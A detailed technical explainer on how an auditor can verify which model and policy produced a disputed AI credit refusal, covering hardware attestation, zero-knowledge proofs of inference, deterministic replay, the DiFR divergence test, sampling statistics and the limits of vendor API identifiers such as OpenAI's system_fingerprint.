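The processor computes the launch measurement itself, but it doesn't hash the weights. It signs whatever the software puts into the data field, so a dishonest lender could write a serving program that loads a harsh model and always reports the fingerprint 7be1…c09a. Only the launch measurement would reveal the substitution, because a different program has a different digest.

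The auditor therefore has to know what the measured program does. If its source code is public and the build is reproducible (anyone who compiles the code gets the same bytes), she can compute the expected measurement and read the lines that hash the weights. If the lender only gives her a number to compare, she learns that a program with that digest was running, but not what it does. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, notes that researchers raised this objection as early as 2004.

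The operating system can do the hashing instead. Linux has a component that logs the digest of each file that software opens, and a protected register can hold a running hash of that log. Software can add entries to the running hash but can't remove them. The auditor then relies on the measured operating system for the file digests, but she still has to check that the serving program used those files.

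### The Trusted Model Environment

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* applies attestation to language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Its three signed statements, about the model, the inputs and the output, would cover most of the lender's record.

| Attestation | What the software hashes | What the lender would have to add |
|---|---|---|
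| Model | The base weights and the adapter | The tokenizer, configuration and prompt template |
| Input | Each private input, before the computation starts | The sampling settings and the seed |
| Inference | The system prompt, the output and the two attestations above | The policy hash and the verdict |

The inference attestation contains the other two, so nobody can later swap in a different model or bank statement without invalidating it. It ties the score of 71 to the model and the application. The refusal came afterwards, when Open Policy Agent compared the score with the limit. If that comparison happened outside the protected environment, an employee could have substituted a different limit without changing the score, so the lender should run Open Policy Agent inside the environment too.

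*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* handles a similar problem with its output filter. One model checks each answer for private information, and if it finds any, the filter rewrites the answer. Each step has its own attestation, so a verifier can follow the text from the original answer to the released one.

The paper states that hashes of private values reveal nothing about them. This is too strong for short inputs, which still need salts.

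In one of the paper's applications, producing a separate hardware report for each answer increased the running time by 0.07% to 0.13%. Having the hardware attest a key once, then signing with that key, increased it by at most 0.005%.

### Hashing the weights once

The software in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hashes the weights at startup, which took 58 to 65 seconds depending on the model, and reuses the digest for every answer. Parallel hashing should shorten the wait. Reusing the digest is reasonable but has two weaknesses.

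The first is the disk, which the host controls. If the serving program hashes a file and then reads it again to load it, the host can supply different bytes the second time. The program has to hash the copy already in protected memory. The paper's software does this for inputs. If data is too large for that memory, the software checks it against the expected digest each time it reads any of it. The lender should treat weights the same way.

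The second is the serving program, which can still change the weights even though the protected environment keeps other software away from them. Many serving programs accept a command to load a new adapter while they run. The startup digest would then be out of date, but every attestation would still carry a valid signature. The auditor should look for such commands in the source code. A well-written program would either reject them or hash the new files and obtain a new attestation before answering more requests.

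### Test results for a model the auditor can't see

The lender may refuse to show the auditor its adapter, which it trained on private loan data. She can still match the fingerprint in the hardware report with the one in the record, but she can't examine the model behind it. Imamura proposes a way to attach test results to such a file. (His *Attestable Audit* is a separate design from the similarly named *Attestable Audits* of 2025.)

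A test program runs in its own protected environment. It receives the private file, hashes it, runs a public set of tests and puts the file's digest, the test settings and the results into a hardware-signed report. For example, the program could score 5,000 invented applications in pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex, then report how often the two verdicts in a pair differed. If the digest in the test report equals the one the serving program reported in March, the auditor knows how the running model did on those tests without seeing its weights.

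She has to be able to inspect the test program for the same reason she has to be able to inspect the serving program. She should also choose the tests, because the lender could otherwise run many tests and show her only the favourable results. Imamura says the design could be used with model weights, but his prototype runs a security checker on Python code, so nobody has yet shown how well the design works for a large model.

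### A public log of measurements

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for the user's own device, is a large-scale example of an operator publishing launch measurements. Apple records the measurements of the service's software in a public log that allows no deletions, and it publishes the software images so that outsiders can check them against the log. A user's device sends its request only to servers whose software measurements appear in the log.

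When Apple announced the service in 2024, it described these as measurements of code and listed the operating system, applications and executables. An entry for the code doesn't by itself identify the weights. Before relying on such a log, an auditor would have to find an entry that covers the model files, or code in the published image that checks those files against a fixed digest.

### The cost on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs

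*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models running with and without confidential computing on one server with eight B200 GPUs. With suitable settings, confidential computing reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With standard or badly chosen settings, it reduced throughput by 30% to 40%.

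Most of that difference came from the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. Protection encrypts them, which raised the time for each command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. The test program sent about 181 commands to generate one piece of text. Protection made this step take 2.41 times as long when the program sent the commands one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it recorded the sequence in advance and sent it as one unit.

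Asad and Grunseid work at the company Confidential.ai. They did not test whether the protection withstands attack. They also left out the time for startup and attestation, so hashing the weights adds time beyond what they measured.

### What the auditor still has to trust

The auditor has to trust the companies that made the processor and the GPU, because the authenticity of every report depends on their keys. She also has to trust the firmware, the low-level software that these companies supply for the chips. Researchers have published attacks on several kinds of protected hardware, and some exposed secret keys. Anyone who obtained the key that signs the reports could forge a convincing report for a model that never ran.

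If the server is in the lender's own building, the lender's staff can open the case, even though the lender is the party under audit. Designers of these systems usually aim to protect a customer from the company that hosts the machine, and often leave physical attacks aside, as Chantasantitam and colleagues do. The evidence is stronger if another company runs the data centre and keeps the lender's staff away from the machine.

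### Proofs without trusted hardware

A proof of inference shows that an output follows from a particular model and input. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) writes the claim as *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *F* is the exact procedure, *W* is the weights, *x* is the prompt, *r* is the seed for the random choices and *y* is the output. The auditor can check the proof without the weights. If the proof is also *zero-knowledge*, it reveals nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

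The basic idea is that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. A language model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, describe a simple check for this, which the mathematician Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the lender claims that *W* times *X* gives *Y*:

```
W = 1  2      X = 5  6      Y = 19  22
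    3  4          7  8          43  50
```

The auditor picks two random numbers, say 2 and 5. Twice the first row of *Y* plus five times the second is (253, 294). The same combination of the rows of *W* is (17, 24), and multiplying that by *X* also gives (253, 294). If the lender had changed the 50 to 51, the last number would have been 299 and the check would have failed. For two tables of 4,096 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, and the check takes about 50 million.

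The lender must not know the random numbers in advance. If it knew they were 2 and 5, it could replace 22 and 50 with 27 and 48, and the check would still give 294. In a real proof system, the lender first commits to all the values in the calculation, much as a digest commits it to a file. The software then derives the random numbers from a hash of those commitments. Real proof systems also use more elaborate checks, which let the auditor verify the result without seeing *W*.

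### The commitment to the weights

If *W* were not fixed, the proof would show only that some set of weights gives this application a score of 71, and the lender could easily find such weights. The proof therefore has to refer to a commitment to *W* that the lender published before the decision, for example in the witness's copy of the registry.

This commitment differs from the model fingerprint because it covers the weights in the proof system's format. In Solberg's system, it is the root of a Merkle tree. If the model is openly available, anyone can convert its weights with a published program and recompute the root. The lender should list both the commitment and the fingerprint in the registry. If the adapter is secret, the auditor needs other evidence that they belong to the same model, such as a report from a conversion program that ran in protected hardware.

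The seed needs the same care. If one seed in twenty would push an applicant's score above 65, a lender that tried twenty seeds would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one that does, and the proof for that seed would be valid. Solberg avoids this by deriving the seed from a number that the client supplies.

A proof shows that the registered model gives this output for this input, which may be all the auditor needs in a dispute about one refusal. It doesn't show which machine did the calculation or when. The lender could even produce the proof in October.

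### Proving an integer version of the model

Models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after each step. The rounding can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server handles at once, so the same input doesn't always give exactly the same result. Most proof systems need a calculation with a single correct answer, so their designers replace the model with an integer version, which uses whole numbers and fixed rounding rules.

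The two versions often give different predictions. Solberg's integer version had the same most likely next word or word fragment as the original at 86.3% of positions in a collection of Wikipedia text. Lim and Yong found about 85% agreement for theirs. In an earlier attempt, they kept too few digits in the values that pass from layer to layer, and the model produced nonsense.

The two versions can agree more closely on whole tasks than these figures suggest. On two Qwen3 models, Solberg's integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a school mathematics test. But one applicant's case can depend on a single number. Suppose the ordinary model gives her a score of 66 and the integer version gives 64. If the lender served the ordinary model, it has no valid proof for the refusal, even though it acted honestly. If both versions give 71,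 the lender can produce a proof, but the proof describes a calculation that its server didn't carry out in March.

The lender can remove the discrepancy by serving the integer version to applicants. It then has to test that version for accuracy and fairness and register it as a separate model.

### What proofs cost

FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, produces zero-knowledge proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion weights. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary deployment on eight H100 GPUs takes for prefill, the stage in which a model reads its prompt. Despite the similar name, *FlashProve-Next* is Song's own proposal for a different system.

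*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a proving time of 388 seconds for zkLLM, an older system, on a model with 7 billion weights. These measurements come from different hardware and different lengths of text, so they show only roughly how long proving takes.

| System | Reported by | Model | Proving cost | Keeps the weights secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
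| zkLLM | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | Song | Llama 4 Maverick | 71 to 93 times prefill | Yes |
| Sable | Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve-Next, sampled | Song | Qwen3-0.6B | About 570 seconds, or 103 times inference | By design, but the security proof is incomplete |
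| Sampled layerwise proofs | Lim and Yong | Llama-2-70B | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 parts | No |

Solberg estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, and the auditor can check it in about 19 seconds on one processor core. That is too slow for a busy chat service but acceptable for a disputed loan. However, the proof is 135 MiB and leaks a little information about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would be enough to reveal a secret model.

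According to Solberg, FlashProve's published measurements cover passages of 1,024 tokens, which is too short for months of bank statements. By default, its proof covers only the single most likely next token. That might suit a lender whose model outputs only a score that fits into one token.

### Proving a sample of the calculation

Lim and Yong reduce the work by having the operator prove only part of the calculation. The operator divides the model into consecutive chunks and commits to the values that pass between them. After that, a random challenge selects which chunks the operator must prove. The operator must always prove the first and last chunks, because they connect the calculation to the prompt and the answer.

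On Llama-2-70B, they proved those two and three of the remaining 161 chunks. If the lender had used a completely different model, all the chunks would be wrong and any sample would reveal the substitution. If half of the 161 were wrong, three random choices would find at least one about 87% of the time. But if only one was wrong, as could happen if an adapter altered a single layer, the chance would be 3 in 161, or 1.9%. If that fault persisted, the auditor would need 37 independent checks for an even chance of finding it.

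Someone other than the lender has to supply the challenge, after the lender has made its commitments. Otherwise, the lender could invent some values, see which chunks the challenge selects, and try again until the challenge misses the invented values. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds. The witness could supply the challenge, provided it accepts only one set of commitments for each application.

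Their system still proves an integer version. Song proposes checking random steps of the ordinary floating-point calculation instead. The operator publishes a commitment to the deployed weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. While the model runs, the server records intermediate values. Afterwards, a separate program proves that the randomly chosen steps are correct to within the rounding error the hardware may introduce. Each step starts from the recorded values, so small errors don't build up from one step to the next. An honest operator doesn't have to change how it serves the model.

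The thresholds are too loose for the lender's case. With Song's default settings, an operator could skip just under half of the computing work, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Lowering both thresholds to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the computing required about 6.6 times. Even then, the lender could change the score from 64 to 71 in a long written assessment, because that would alter only one or two tokens, far below the threshold. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee. The design is meant to catch companies that quietly serve a cheaper model, which changes most of the calculation.

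It is also early work, a preprint by one independent researcher. The full proof of a reply in the table used 153 samples and a model with only 0.6 billion weights. Because proving took about 103 times as long as answering, Song suggests proving about 1% of replies, chosen at random after the operator has committed to all of them.

Attestation takes little enough computation that the lender can use it on every decision, whereas a proof makes sense for the few that applicants dispute. The lender has to prepare for both before the decision, by saving the hardware reports and serving a model whose output it can later prove. If the lender lets the auditor use the weights, she can rerun the application herself with much less computation than a proof requires.

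## Replaying logged decisions

The auditor can replay the disputed refusal on the preserved model and policy. She can also replay a random sample of other decisions to look for faults that no applicant has reported. But a language model may give a different answer the second time even if the lender did nothing wrong.

### The procedure

To check a sample, the auditor works through these steps:

1. She checks the log's length and latest hash against the witness's copy, then draws record numbers with her own random number generator. The lender must not know in advance which records she will draw.
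2. She uses the fingerprint and policy hash in each record to fetch the model and policy, and recomputes both digests.
3. She hashes the stored input with its salt and compares the result with the input fingerprint.
4. She runs the model on that input with all outside connections switched off, so that the replay can't send a letter or fetch October's credit-bureau file.
5. She passes the new score to Open Policy Agent, with the March rules and the March date.
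6. She compares the score, the text and the verdict with the record.

She should also apply the policy to the logged score. If the March rules give a refusal for the logged score of 71 but the rerun model returns 58, the policy step is sound and she can concentrate on the model.

| Step | What the lender must have kept |
|---|---|
| Draw the records | The complete log, with the hashes that the witness stored |
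| Fetch the model | The weights, adapter, tokenizer, configuration and prompt template |
| Fetch the policy | The rules, limits, later patches and flags |
| Check the input | The exact prompt, every outside reply and the salts |
| Rerun the model | The serving software and its options, the number format, the type and number of GPUs, the sampling settings and the seed |
| Rerun the policy | The release of Open Policy Agent and its startup options |
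| Compare | The full output, including any decimals in the score |

The lender will have erased some inputs on schedule. The auditor should report the affected records as unchecked. If she replaced them with other records, a dishonest lender could delete the inputs it didn't want her to replay.

### Exact replay of a small model

A conventional scoring model might multiply 20 numbers about an applicant by 20 weights and add up the results. If the same program repeats the calculation in the same order on the same kind of processor, the score will match the logged one to the last digit, so any difference needs an explanation.

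A newer mathematical library may add the numbers in another order and change the last few digits of the score. The lender and the auditor can allow for this by agreeing on a tolerance, such as a billionth of a point, before the replay. The tolerance matters only for an applicant whose score is almost exactly on the threshold.

### Why a language model may answer differently

Language models usually calculate with numbers that keep only a few significant digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds this to 101.

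Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order of the additions varies on a busy server. The server handles several requests together as a batch, and the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, may group the additions differently for different batch sizes. The applicant's result can therefore depend on how many other requests the server was handling at 10:42.

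Replaying a logged decision can give a different result if the input is processed in a batch of a different size. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of numbers by a table, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and got different results for that row. People often blame the random order in which a GPU's parallel tasks finish, but the lab got identical results when it multiplied the same two tables 1,000 times. A lender could log the whole batch so that one decision can be replayed, but the auditor would then need the other applicants' data.

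These small differences matter even at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different outputs. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* (msuiche) reports that all the outputs were the same for the first 102 tokens. The test used only one prompt, but it suggests that short answers are easier to reproduce than long ones.

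### Number formats and hardware

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much the hardware and the number format affect a model's output. They ran four models with 7 to 8 billion weights at temperature zero, using the serving program vLLM. They tested each model in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32).

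They repeated this with three number formats. BF16 and FP16 both take 16 bits per number, but BF16 keeps fewer significant digits. FP32 takes 32 bits and keeps many more. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics test across the 12 set-ups.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
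| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The test has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the accuracy by 3.3 points. The effect is clearer on MATH500, a larger set. Across the 12 set-ups, the first model in the table gave differing answers to over 90% of the problems with BF16 and 2.2% with FP32.

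Yuan and colleagues give an example of how two runs can produce different answers. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each word the model generates depends on the words before it, so one changed word can alter everything after it. The two reasoning models, which write long calculations before answering, varied most. A lender should therefore expect more mismatches from a model that reasons at length before giving a score than from one that returns the score at once.

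FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time the model needs. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers diverged. Neither method can make an old record reproducible, because a replay in FP32 may differ from an answer that the server produced in BF16. The lender therefore has to choose the method before it makes the decision.

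### Deterministic serving

A server can avoid the batch problem by using kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With such kernels, all of Thinking Machines Lab's repeated runs gave the same output, according to a forum summary also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, added a deterministic mode based on these kernels in September 2025. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests on Qwen3-8B, each with 50 trials, in which the other requests in a prompt's batch varied. The ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs in a single test, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, so answers can be reproduced at temperatures above zero.

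Requests took about 34% longer on average with the two faster of the three attention programs tested, compared with 61.5% in Thinking Machines Lab's version. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At release, the mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, or models split across more than two GPUs. A lender should check whether the current release still has these limits.

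Even this mode guarantees a match only on the same hardware and software, so the lender has to preserve the complete serving program and record the type of GPU. If the lender has replaced its GPUs by October, the auditor would have to rent the old type.

A simpler option for a lender with few applications is to process each one in its own batch and switch off the cache that reuses work from earlier requests. This keeps the batch size constant but wastes much of the GPU's capacity.

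### Scoring the divergence with DiFR

If the lender used an ordinary server in March, the auditor needs a test that tolerates small numerical differences. Karvonen and colleagues propose such a test, called DiFR ("divergence from reference"). Its main version, Token-DiFR, compares each logged token with the token the auditor's copy of the model would have chosen at that point.

The auditor gives the model the logged prompt and answer as one text, rather than generating a new answer, and the model computes scores for every possible next token at each position. The model always continues from the logged words, so one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. A model also typically processes a finished text three to ten times as fast as it generates one, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

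At temperatures above zero, the auditor must also reproduce the random choices. Many serving programs, including vLLM, add a random number to each token's score and take the token with the highest total. The seed fixes the random numbers. For token *i*, the total is *z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ, where *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score, *T* is the temperature and *g*ᵢ is the random number. At a temperature of 1, one position might look like this:

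| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "missed" | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| "late" | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| "regular" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The auditor's copy chooses "late". The divergence is the highest total minus the total for the logged token. If the log also has "late", the divergence is 0. If it has "missed", the divergence is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it has "regular", the divergence is 1.4, which is harder to explain by rounding.

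She caps very large divergence values so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate, then averages over many tokens. She compares the average with a threshold she set from honest runs.

The auditor has to know how the lender's server used the seed to choose tokens, because some programs use a different method that produces different tokens from the same seed. At temperature zero, the choice doesn't depend on random numbers, so she doesn't need the seed.

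### How well DiFR detects a changed model

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts. The results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from a faulty set-up has a higher average divergence than one from an honest set-up, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The last two columns cover only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches, and 0.5 again means guessing.

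| Fault | AUC, 300 tokens | Under 1% false alarms, 300 tokens | Under 1% false alarms, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | 0.9993 | 0.9768 | 1.0000 |
| Cache of earlier text stored in 8 bits | 0.9218 | 0.5866 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5561 | 0.4977 | 0.4975 |

The test is therefore very good at detecting a model the lender has quantised to 4 bits, but with this averaging method it missed the small temperature change even after 10,000 tokens. When the auditor's hardware and software matched the operator's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect that change too.

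The lender's model may return only a score, which takes one or two tokens. The auditor would then have to combine a few hundred decisions to reach 300 tokens, and she couldn't tell from a high average which of them were wrong.

A single token can still be informative if it diverges a lot. With matching hardware and software, only about 1 honest token in 10,000 diverged by more than 0.91. If the first digit of the logged score diverged by 5, the auditor would have good reason to investigate that refusal. But if the model gave 64 and 71 almost equal probability, she couldn't distinguish an employee's edit from rounding.

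If the lender didn't log the seed, the person checking the decision can measure how improbable the logged tokens are under the model. Karvonen and colleagues found that detecting faults such as quantisation this way takes roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples as it does with the seed. An operator can also defeat this check by adjusting the temperature until the average improbability looks right.

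### DiFR's false alarms

A correct set-up can diverge from the reference as much as a faulty one if it runs on different software. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B correctly on Hugging Face software and compared the results with their vLLM reference. About 1 token in 100 diverged by more than 2.26, and overall the extreme values were as large as those from the 8-bit cache. They left these runs out of the honest group for their main results, including the table above. With the runs included, the 8-bit cache became difficult to detect, although the test still detected the 4-bit weights.

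In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Two with high divergence, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt template, which probably explained much of the difference. They treat high divergence as a sign of a different set-up, not proof of a worse model. An unrecorded change of template would still be a finding for the auditor, because the model fingerprint should cover the template.

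The auditor can reduce false alarms by using the same serving software and type of GPU as the lender. She should also agree on the threshold before she sees the results. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check, needs extra logging and a modified test, which Karvonen and colleagues outlined but didn't evaluate.

### Matching internal activations

A model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, before it chooses a token. The server can save a compressed copy of some of them with each decision, and the auditor can recompute them from the preserved weights and the logged text. In Activation-DiFR, a second method from Karvonen and colleagues, the server and the auditor compress the activations with the same random projection and measure the distance between the compressed versions. Activations differ slightly even when the chosen tokens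 are the same, so this method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens.

Matching activations show that the model processed the text, but not that the model generated it, because a language model can compute activations for any text. Suppose an employee types "risk score 71", runs the registered model over the application and the typed answer, and saves the activations. The auditor will get a perfect match, although the model would have given a score of 58.

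Rinberg and colleagues make the same objection to activation checks. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), which uses cryptographic commitments to activations, also acknowledges that the commitment checks alone "do not establish provenance".

Activation checks still help against an operator that wants to save money with a cheaper model, because the operator would also have to run the correct model to produce matching activations. To catch the typed score, the auditor also has to check the choice of tokens. Token-DiFR would show a large divergence if 71 was an unlikely answer. Neither test shows when or on which server the model ran, so the auditor still needs attestation for the runtime link.

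### How many decisions to replay

Suppose a fraction *r* of the lender's records name a model or policy that did not produce the decision. A random record is sound with probability 1 − *r*. If the auditor draws *k* records independently, the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *r*)^*k*. Her chance of drawing at least one bad record is therefore:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*

If 1% of the records are bad and an auditor replays 300 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one bad record is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This assumes that a replay always exposes a bad record and never flags a sound one.

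| Share of bad records | Replays for a 95% chance | Replays for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record, an auditor needs to replay about 3 divided by the share of bad records, chosen at random. If 1% of the records are bad, that is about 300 replays. The size of the log hardly matters unless she replays a large part of it. If the log has only 1,000 records, 10 of them bad, replaying 300 different ones raises her chance to about 97%.

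Sampling is a poor way to find a single altered decision. If an employee changed one refusal among 20,000, a sample of 300 would include it only 1.5% of the time. The auditor should always replay the disputed decision itself and use the sample to look for faults that affect many decisions.

### When the replay test makes mistakes

A test may miss some bad records. If it exposes a bad record with probability *d*, each replay finds one with probability *r* × *d*, and the chance of finding at least one in *k* replays becomes 1 − (1 − *rd*)^*k*. With 1% bad records and a test that exposes 60% of them, 300 replays give about an 84% chance of finding at least one. The auditor would need 498 replays to get back to 95%.

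False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose the test also flags 1% of sound records. Even if every record in the log is sound, the chance of at least one flag in 300 replays is 1 − 0.99^300, again about 95%. If 1% of the records are bad, she can expect about three false flags and two true ones, so a flag by itself is weak evidence that a record is bad.

She should therefore check each flagged record with a stricter test, such as replaying it on the original type of GPU with the original software. Rerunning the same test on the same machine may repeat the mistake. If the two tests together flag only 1 sound record in 10,000, the chance of any false finding in 300 replays falls to about 3%.

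Averaging the divergence over all 300 records isn't a substitute, because the good results for detecting 4-bit weights assume that the quantised model produced every token. In the raw data for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average divergence was about 0.05 for the 4-bit model and about 0.02 for an honest run on an older type of GPU. If the 4-bit model made only 1% of the decisions, it would raise the average by about 0.0005, which the difference between the GPUs would easily hide.

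## When the model is behind a vendor's API

An auditor can replay a decision only if someone has kept the model. Suppose the lender sent each application to a vendor, which ran a private model and returned the score. The lender would never have had the weights, so it couldn't compute a model fingerprint or give the auditor a copy.

The lender could still compute the policy hash, because it applies the limit of 65 itself. It could also hash the exact request it sent. But the vendor may add its own system prompt or filter the text before the model reads it, and the lender's input fingerprint wouldn't cover those changes.

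### What the lender can log

| Field | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model name requested | `scorer-5` | The vendor can point the name at a newer model |
| Model name returned | `scorer-5-2026-01-15` | It is only the vendor's statement of which model answered |
| Vendor's request number | `resp_83ac…` | It helps only while the vendor keeps its own log |
| Vendor identifier | `v_19d2…` | Only the vendor knows what it covers |
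| Settings | Temperature 0, seed 412 | The vendor may ignore some of them |

A model name with a date usually refers to a snapshot, a version that the vendor promises not to replace. The lender should request the snapshot by name and log the model name that the API returns, in case the two names differ.

The same advice applies to other settings, such as the service tier. According to *Chat*, OpenAI's reference for its Chat Completions API, when a request sets a service tier, the reply includes the tier OpenAI actually used, which may differ from the one requested. Customers can also attach up to 16 labels to a stored reply. The lender could attach its request number, 5118, so that its record and OpenAI's refer to each other.

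The main vendors return similar fields:

| API | Model name | Request number | Other useful fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | `model` | `id` | Time, service tier, `system_fingerprint` (deprecated) |
| OpenAI, Responses | `model` | `id` | Time, cyber access programme |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | `model` | `id` | Time, filter results, `system_fingerprint` |
| Anthropic, Messages | `model` | `id`, and another in the reply's headers | Reason the model stopped |
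| Google, Gemini | `modelVersion` | `responseId` | Reason the model stopped |

The OpenAI rows describe its APIs in late 2026. The other rows describe the vendors' APIs in 2025, so a lender should check them against the current references. No vendor in the table documents any of these fields as a digest of the model's files.

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the requested name may not identify a model. The sample code in Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* sends the name the customer chose for its deployment. A lender that called its deployment "credit" would have to log the returned model name as well. Microsoft's sample reply also contains separate results from filters on the prompt and the answer. The lender should keep these filter results with its policy hash, because the vendor's filter can block an answer that the lender's own rules would allow.

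### OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`

OpenAI introduced the `system_fingerprint` field in November 2023, together with a seed that customers could set to make answers more repeatable. Its since-archived guide, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), describes the field's value as an identifier for the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings that produced an answer. According to the guide, the value changes when the customer changes the request's parameters, or when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers, perhaps a few times a year.

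The guide's example doesn't fit the first part of that description. OpenAI asked for a short news item five times at a temperature of 0.7 without a seed, then five times at a temperature of 0 with the seed 123. All ten answers had the `system_fingerprint` `fp_772e8125bb`. The five answers with a fixed seed included four different texts, so a matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee a matching answer either. Microsoft warns that answers often vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same.

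Customers soon found that one model could return several fingerprint values. In the forum thread *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer describes sending the same one-word prompt to several OpenAI models and counting the values returned. Ten calls to `gpt-4-1106-preview` returned five different values. In 100 calls to `gpt-4-turbo`, four values appeared 54, 32, 10 and 4 times. If those shares were typical, two calls to that model would return different values about 59% of the time.

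Fixing the seed made no difference. When the developer repeated the test on 29 April, apparently in 2024, every value was new, even for the dated snapshots. Another user suggested that the value might depend on the type of GPU, but nobody in the thread could confirm this. The counts come from one customer and an old set of models, though the developer posted the code.

If an auditor gets a different value in October from the one in the March record, she can't tell whether the weights have changed, because OpenAI may only have moved the request to a different group of servers. If the values match, she still has to trust OpenAI's claim that the same system answered.

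She can't recompute the value because she doesn't have the weights or the server settings. Even if she had both, she would need to know which bytes OpenAI hashes, if any, and in what order. The guide doesn't explain this, and the code could be a label from an internal database. So `system_fingerprint` is a vendor identifier despite its name, and the lender shouldn't put it in the model fingerprint field.

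By September 2026, OpenAI had marked the field as deprecated, meaning it may be removed. OpenAI also recommends its newer Responses API for new projects. A lender that still receives the value should log it, since an unfamiliar value is a simple signal to rerun some test applications, but it shouldn't design a new record that depends on the field.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of some answers from Anthropic's Claude models, as Anthropic explained that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests for that model at first, but 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second, a wrong setting on some servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. In the third,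 a compiler bug could make the software overlook the most probable next token.

Customers requested the same model names throughout, so a log of names alone wouldn't have shown that anything was wrong. A fingerprint of the weights wouldn't have revealed the second and third faults either, because they arose in the software and settings used to generate text from the weights.

A lender can look for such faults by sending the vendor the same invented applications every day and comparing the scores. With 50 test applications, a fault affecting 16% of requests would reach about eight of them. A fault affecting 0.8% would reach at least one of them on only about 33% of days, and even then the score might be normal. The lender would need the vendor's logs to find out whether a particular applicant's request had gone to a faulty server.

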